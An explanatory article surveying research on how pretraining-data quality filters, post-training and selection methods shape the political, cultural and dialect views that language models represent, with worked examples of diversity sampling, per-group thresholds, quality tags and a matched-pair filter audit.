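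Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and training on right-leaning text moved them right. The clearest case was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03, on the liberal side, after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller, and neither more text nor more passes over it pushed RoBERTa to the extremes. The political compass test has well-known faults, including vague statements. It also measures a model's default opinions, so a model that moved left may still have been able to argue for right-leaning positions.

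In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) post-trained three base models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. When asked reworded versions of those questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance. A group that supplied 30% of the training answers generally got less than 30% of the model's agreement. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the training proportions. If pretraining works similarly, a view could fade from a model's default answers long before it disappears from the corpus.

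### Countries, religions and politics

Current models leave out many views that people hold. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,208 Americans write their opinions on some of 60 questions, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well answers from eight models represented their views. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a view as covered if its holders gave an average rating of at least four out of five.

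Each of the eight models covered between 35% and 41% of the views. Weighted by the popularity of each view, the average score was 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 that a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question. But the score may exaggerate the problem, because a balanced answer can leave everyone feeling only partly represented. Counting a view as covered if any model represented it raised coverage to 69%, so many views missing from one model's answers were present in another's.

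*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models presented a narrower range of views after a user revealed their own belief.

*POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for on request. Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were socially liberal but economically right-wing, though they would argue for views further left than their own default. A shortage of training material seems unlikely to explain the gap on socially liberal, economically right-wing positions, given how much right-leaning text OLMo-2's corpus contains. Newer Llama models accepted a wider range of positions than older ones.

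*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in different countries. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking in a country's language, without naming the country, barely helped and often made the match worse. GPT-5.4's average distance from a country's answers was 0.34 by default, 0.31 when it played a person from that country and 0.27 when it predicted what such a person would say. Prediction also worked best for two of the other three models. The improvement was largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on trust in institutions and democracy. Each model gave one answer per question, so its distance could never reach zero where people in a country disagreed.

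The evidence on religion is mixed. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini's match with public opinion was about 90% on questions that mentioned religion and 95% on others, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar gap. The researchers describe religious questions as the worst represented, but in their results GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on questions about demographics, at 89%.

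*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) found that Hindus appeared too often in generated stories about rituals in four Indian states. In three of the states, this persisted even when the prompt asked for diversity. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that models' answers to everyday ethical questions generally did not mention religion.

### Do base models represent people better?

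Sorensen and colleagues found that base models usually represent a population better than post-trained models do, as one might expect given that post-training narrows a model's answers. For example, the distance between Gemma 7B's answers and those of Americans was 0.36 before post-training and 0.52 after, where zero is a perfect match.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result depends on the task. In one task, models answered 59 questions about the US economy in their own words, as if they were individual respondents, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, models directly predicted the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance for the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

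| Model | Answering as individuals, base | Answering as individuals, post-trained | Predicting percentages, base | Predicting percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much better at answering as individuals, but on this measure they hardly beat guessing an even split between the options, which scores 0.271 (lower is better). They did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The post-trained models were mostly better at predicting percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.142. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

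Other studies support this division. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o was further from US survey results when it played 100 different people (a distance of 0.46) than when it described how people's answers were split (0.22). *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were more accurate than post-trained models on questions that divide people, and less accurate on questions where most people agree.

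A model that repeats the majority view may therefore be able to report how many people reject it. It could have learned this from a few news reports about polls, which might pass a quality filter even if the dissenters' own writing does not. A model can report that 20% of people hold a view without being able to explain how they would defend it.

### Groups of models agree too easily

Some researchers use groups of AI agents to simulate public debate, where a minority can hold out or change other people's minds. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested such simulations on 100 recorded human discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. For each participant, Shao created an agent that started with that person's initial answer, then let the agents discuss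 the puzzle.

Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The matching AI groups fully agreed 85% of the time when a model ran in its ordinary chat mode and 96% of the time in its reasoning mode. Agreement did not indicate accuracy, since 74% of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer when Shao replaced the usual letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern".

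The puzzle has a correct solution, unlike a dispute about values. In a small trial with 20 people discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the humans did. Experiments with AI groups may therefore overestimate or underestimate how long a minority view survives.

### Silencing people or protecting them

Critics of heavy filtering call the practice a form of epistemic injustice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced this term in a 2007 book to describe wrongs done to people as knowers. She described two kinds. Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners believe someone less because of prejudice, as when police doubt a witness because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it struggled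 to explain to others, or even to themselves, what was wrong.

A filter that scores a clear explanation lower because of its dialect resembles the first kind. The second could arise if a filter removes a community's own writing but keeps what outsiders say about it. The fit is imperfect because Fricker's account of testimonial injustice concerns a prejudiced listener, and filters mostly do not judge whether anyone is telling the truth. The audits of word lists and dialect give the charge some support, though they seldom separate a group's writing from spam or pornography that uses similar words. Feng and colleagues warn that filtering out political bias risks "censorship and exclusion from political participation".

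Defenders of filtering reply that hateful text harms the same groups, because a model trained on it may repeat it to users. Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters reduced that risk but also made models worse at recognizing toxic text, which matters if the models will be used to moderate what people post. The case for filtering is stronger for dangerous text, such as instructions for making a weapon, because it doesn't express any group's values.

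Text can keep its political slant after hateful posts are removed. Feng and colleagues used a classifier to filter such posts out of their partisan collections, and training on the remaining text still shifted the models' opinions. The slant of the training text also affected hate speech detection. After further training for that task, the left-leaning versions of RoBERTa were better at detecting attacks on Black and LGBTQ people, and the right-leaning versions were generally better at detecting attacks on white people and men. The differences were mostly one or two percentage points. Combining the partisan models worked better than using any one of them, although combining models often helps even when they have no political differences.

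More text about a group might also teach a model more stereotypes. When Shankar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to choose the more plausible of two scenarios about Indian religious groups, it tended to choose negative ones for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, but positive ones for Hindus, Sikhs and Christians. The researchers suspect the model absorbed stereotypes from the web, but did not examine its training text. A group's size does not explain the pattern, because Sikhs and Christians are also small minorities in India. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results suggest that post-training is partly responsible, since only the post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups.

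### Can developers add values later?

A narrow corpus matters less if developers can restore missing views after pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that this is possible, at least for multiple-choice opinions. They first trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour one party to different degrees. Fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of example answers then brought every version back to equal agreement with both parties, but preference training on a balanced mixture left most of the original lean in place. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach even a small model to present several perspectives in one answer.

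*Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers strongly shaped a model's stances and that later preference training changed them little. One small Llama model took a neutral stance on immigration 38% of the time after training on a collection of chatbot conversations, but 1% when trained instead on another set of examples.

But some leanings from pretraining persist. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which developers build from existing language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The researchers found the same difference in the base models,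 and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. They did not trace the difference to particular text, so it may be unrelated to filtering.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding favourable discussion of AI to the pretraining corpus improved a model's behaviour, and that the improvement survived post-training. The study concerned attitudes to AI, not the values of human groups, but its result makes it harder to assume that post-training erases whatever a model learned from its corpus.

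Liu and colleagues' models also only had to choose between answers given in the question. To teach a model to argue for a view absent from its training data, a developer would first have to notice that the view was missing, then collect many examples written by people who hold it.

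## Can a corpus be filtered without narrowing it?

Restoring missing views after pretraining is laborious, so it would be better to keep them in the corpus. A developer could loosen the filter, but this lets in junk along with unusual pages. Mohri and colleagues found that a looser filter does less harm when computing power is plentiful. More selective methods are meant to keep the unusual pages without the junk.

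### Selecting for diversity

A quality filter scores each page separately, so it may keep a thousand nearly interchangeable pages. Diversity methods instead score a page by what it would add to the pages already chosen. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* describes one such method. A small model converts the first 512 tokens of each page into an embedding. The algorithm then takes 1,024 pages at a time, picks a few at random, adds the pages with the highest leverage scores, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until it has chosen the desired share. The leverage score of a page is

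ℓ = Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

where zᵢ² is the share of the page's embedding that lies in direction i, σᵢ² is the same share averaged over the pages already chosen, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose embeddings have only three directions: cooking, software and beekeeping. The algorithm has chosen 80 pages on cooking, 19 on software and one on beekeeping, and λ is 1/300.

| Candidate page | Leverage score |
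|---|---|
| Cookery | 1.2 |
| Software | 5.2 |
| Half cookery, half beekeeping | 38 |
| Beekeeping | 75 |

The algorithm picks the beekeeping page. The next beekeeping page would score only 43, so the algorithm's preference for such pages weakens as it picks more of them. Gibberish unlike anything chosen so far could also score highly, so the researchers applied the usual rules first.

The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 47.7% with random pages, 48.9% with the 40% of pages chosen by leverage score, and 50.2% with the top 40% by the DCLM quality classifier. However, the model trained on the DCLM selection was worse at predicting computer code, needing 2.67 bits per byte against 2.56. A smaller gap remained when the researchers added the same code collection to both training sets.

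Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, combined diversity with quality. They compared pages by their gradients, the changes that training on each page would make to a small model. Two pages that would teach the model much the same thing have similar gradients. Their algorithm gives every page a weight and adjusts all the weights together to maximize

α × log(average quality) + (1 − α) × log(diversity)

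Diversity here is the effective number of different gradient directions, calculated from entropy in the same way as the effective number of topics. Quality is the FineWeb-Edu score, and α sets the balance between the two. The pages with the highest weights form the corpus. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Selection | From DCLM | From FineWeb |
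|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 |

The combination did best on both corpora. On FineWeb, much of its lead over selecting for quality alone comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions on which quality selection did unusually badly. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.6. The method also requires computing a gradient for every page, which Lee and colleagues name as its main limitation.

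Neither study measured diversity of viewpoints. An essay for compulsory hive registration and an essay against it mention the same hives, laws and diseases, so their embeddings may be almost identical. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar problem with chatbot answers that expressed different ideas. An essay may also take more than 512 tokens to reach its conclusion. Gradients might separate opposing arguments better, but someone would have to test this, for example by checking whether the algorithm keeps more of a minority's essays than random selection does.

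### A separate threshold for each group

A developer can also compare each page only with others of its kind. Suppose a crawl has 90,000 pages in standard English and 10,000 in a dialect. Scores are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 10 and an average of 50 for standard English and 45 for the dialect. The developer wants to keep 10,000 pages.

| | One threshold for all | Separate thresholds |
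|---|---|---|
| Minimum score, standard English | 62.4 | 62.8 |
| Minimum score, dialect | 62.4 | 57.8 |
| Standard English pages kept | 10.7% | 10% |
| Dialect pages kept | 4.1% | 10% |
| Average score of pages kept | 67.2 | 67.0 |

Separate thresholds more than double the number of dialect pages and lower the average score by 0.2 points. Whether the extra pages are worth including depends on why the dialect scores lower. If more of its pages are greetings and jokes, keeping the same percentage of dialect pages as of other pages would favour poor pages. If a comparison of texts with the same content showed that the dialect itself accounts for three points of the five-point gap, the developer could lower the dialect's threshold by three points, which would keep about 7% of the dialect pages.

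The Olmo developers' ranking of pages within each topic does not solve this problem, because a beekeeping page in Scots is still ranked against beekeeping pages in standard English. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) warns that a filter for Dutch may score dialects as less Dutch and be more likely to remove them. The corpus's developers inspect borderline pages by hand and adjust the thresholds for each source.

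Choosing thresholds this way takes work. *FineWeb2* (2025) trained 207 models on 29 billion tokens each to compare ways of setting thresholds for filtering rules in nine languages. Keeping the same percentage of pages in every language can also leave very different amounts of text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the best-scoring 10% of the Arabic pages contained so little text that the researchers repeated it ten times.

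The developer also has to know which group a page belongs to. The detector in the dialect audits mostly flagged text that was not in the dialect, so a lower threshold for the pages it flagged would have admitted lists of rappers' names. Setting thresholds for viewpoints would be harder, because someone would have to list the viewpoints in advance.

### Combining filters

Filters with different reference sets reject different pages, so a developer can combine several filters and keep any page that at least one of them scores highly. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) built a corpus for Nvidia this way. They trained two classifiers on educational scores from two AI judges and added the DCLM classifier as a third. Each classifier sorted the pages into twenty equal tiers, and each page received the highest of its three tiers.

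The finished corpus contained 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of original text, about four times as many as DCLM. Eight-billion-parameter models trained on it averaged 57.8 on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for those trained on DCLM. The corpus also included 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining classifiers. Su and colleagues also exempted high-scoring pages from the usual rules and from a perplexity filter, because these had removed 18% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly.

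Wettig and colleagues' retention rates suggest that accepting pages that pass either the FineWeb-Edu or the DCLM classifier would keep at least 43% of fiction, poetry and lyrics, but at most 17.5% of news. Combining filters does little for text that all of them score low, and two of the three classifiers in Nemotron-CC learned from judges that both scored educational value.

Requiring a page to pass every test, as CuraWeb's first model-based stage does, has the opposite effect. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a corpus limited to pages above the median for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. An accurate page with an unusual structure would fail. If the three scores were independent, only one page in eight would qualify.

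But using the highest score from several classifiers also lets in documents that any one of them overrates. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports discovering, after training had begun, that the Nemotron-CC classifiers had given high scores to uninformative translated conversations and advertisements.

A page kept in a lower tier may still never be used to train a model. Nemotron-CC's middle tier holds 46% of its tokens. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano on that tier and the two above it, while *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained without the middle tier and with the highest tiers repeated.

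### Tagging pages instead of deleting them

Quality tags let a model train on low-scoring pages without treating them as examples of good writing. The developer puts a label such as "low" or "high" before each page, and the model learns to predict the text given the label. A user or developer can later put "high" before a prompt to ask for text like the high-scoring pages.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective X Training*, using five labels based on an AI judge's scores for style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture rich in mathematics and code, tagging only some of the mathematics and code. With the tags, its average score on eight benchmarks was 48.7, up from 43.1 without them. In another experiment, which continued the training of an existing model, tagging every document gave almost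 the same average as tagging only this subset. The researchers suggest that the judge's scores are noisier on ordinary web pages.

They also used tagged mathematical text to compare keeping lower-tier text with deleting it. Models trained on the top three tiers did better than models trained on the top two or only the top one. With enough training, the model limited to the top tier began to get worse, probably because it was repeating a small set of texts. The comparison left out the two lowest tiers, where most unconventional writing might end up.

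A model may learn more from a finer score than from a coarse one. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) put FineWeb-Edu scores before each document. With scores to one decimal place, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without metadata, but scores rounded to whole numbers brought no improvement. Every document had already passed FineWeb-Edu's threshold of three, so the experiment does not show what a model can learn from rejected text. Web addresses worked about as well as the fine scores, and a developer can add them without relying on an AI judge.

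Tags can carry the judge's bias into the model. When Cui and colleagues put "high" before requests for short programs, their model often replaced the required function name with a longer, more professional one, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" instead of "find_Volume". It used a wrong name in 58% of its answers, against 4% without a tag, and its score fell from 49.6 to 21.8. When the researchers supplied the name, the model scored 59.4 with "high" and 61.5 with "low", so on this task the label had changed the model's style more than its ability.

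The same could happen with dialect. Suppose the developer in the single-threshold example keeps every page and tags those above the threshold as "high". Dialect would make up 4.1% of the pages tagged "high", the same share as in the filtered corpus. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly would therefore write in dialect as rarely when asked for "high" text as a model trained only on the filtered pages. But the tagged model would also have learned from the dialect pages below the threshold, and a user could draw on that knowledge by leaving out the tag or choosing another.

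Tags can also describe something other than overall quality. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) labelled pages that had narrowly missed the top tier of an Amazon corpus. Selecting pages by labels such as reasoning depth and lasting relevance gave results 6.7% better on reasoning and 13.7% better on coding than the unfiltered top tier. But selecting only pages labelled "completely universal" removed local knowledge and slightly worsened results on MMLU, which includes law and regional history.

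### A corpus with scores but no quality cut-off

Releasing a corpus with labels lets whoever trains on it decide what to filter. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) did this in *RefinedGAW* for 122 million documents collected from German academic websites between 2012 and 2025. They removed duplicates and texts of 300 characters or fewer but did not filter for quality. Each document has 18 labels from their propella model and a score that users can sort by or ignore. About 88% of the German documents had no apparent near-copy in three other German collections, so a different source can add variety beyond what adjusting a filter on the same crawl can provide.

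The researchers did not check the labels or the score against human judgment on this collection. For legal reasons, they released web addresses and labels instead of the texts. When they tried to download a sample in August 2026, they retrieved 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDF files. Among web pages, they retrieved 45% of the top-scoring tenth and 35% of the rest, partly because the top tenth was more recent. Anyone who downloads the collection therefore gets a selection that favours high scores, even though nobody applied a cut-off.

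### How to audit a filter

Developers could measure conventionality bias before they release a corpus or train on it by publishing retention rates for different groups and viewpoints. They would also need to find out why the rates differ. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports how much text from collections of English around the world was kept when preparing it for training. The rate was 100% for Great Britain and Nigeria, 41% for Jamaica and 38% for Canada. The researchers attribute the differences to formatting, transcription quality and completeness, so the low Canadian figure is not evidence of bias against Canadian English.

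A better audit would compare matched pairs. For a dialect, fluent speakers would rewrite standard pages in the dialect and dialect pages in standard English, keeping the content the same. The audit needs both directions because rewriting can itself raise or lower a score. A third version, reworded in equally standard English, would show how often rewording alone changes the filter's decision. For viewpoints, the audit would pair arguments on opposite sides of a question, matched for length, format and reading level. For heterodox claims, it would need the test that uses vindicated claims.

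People who do not know the filter's decisions would then rate each text for accuracy and informativeness. Subject experts should judge accuracy, and raters of dialect texts should include speakers of the dialect. The auditors would decide in advance how far the ratings within a pair may differ, and exclude pairs that exceed that limit.

Next, the auditors would run every text through the whole pipeline at the thresholds the developer uses. Testing only the AI judge would miss errors that the small classifier adds. In *Gaperon* (2025), a report on French and English models, the classifier gave medium or high ratings to 540 of the 1,462 test documents that the judge had rated low.

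Suppose an audit of 1,000 pairs gives these results.

| | Dialect version passes | Dialect version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version passes | 30 | 70 |
| Standard version fails | 20 | 880 |

The filter keeps 10% of the standard versions and 5% of the dialect versions. Only the 90 pairs with different outcomes reveal a preference. The difference in retention and its standard error are

(70 − 20) / 1,000 = 5 percentage points

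√(70 + 20 − (70 − 20)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.94 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 3.2 to 6.8 points. The relative retention rate, r in the earlier formula for a view's share, is 0.5, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.65. With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, the interval for the difference would run from −0.8 to 10.8 points, which includes zero, so the auditors could not rule out that the filter treats both versions alike. Audits of strict filters must be especially large because few texts pass. If several pairs come from one website, the auditors should widen the interval, since those pairs are not independent.

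### The price of a wider corpus

Keeping more text brings in more junk. *FLUX* compares pipelines on the same crawl. Filtering only by web address and language left 71% more tokens than the rules used for DCLM, but the resulting model scored 2.6 points lower than the one trained on DCLM-filtered text. Deleting bad lines instead of whole pages produced a model that scored 0.3 points higher than the DCLM one.

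A looser toxicity filter also lets in more abuse, though keeping some of it may have benefits. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Olmo models on varying amounts of toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic at first, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards with less damage to their other abilities. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes another option, which keeps risky passages in the training text but does not train the model to predict them. That suits abuse better than dialect, because a model trained this way on Scots might learn to understand it without learning to write it.

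Most of these remedies also take extra computing power. Labelling RefinedGAW took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics chips, and each test model for Spokes took 576. An audit of matched pairs needs almost no computing power by comparison. It mainly takes people's time to write and rate the texts, and developers would have to repeat at least the scoring whenever they changed the filter.
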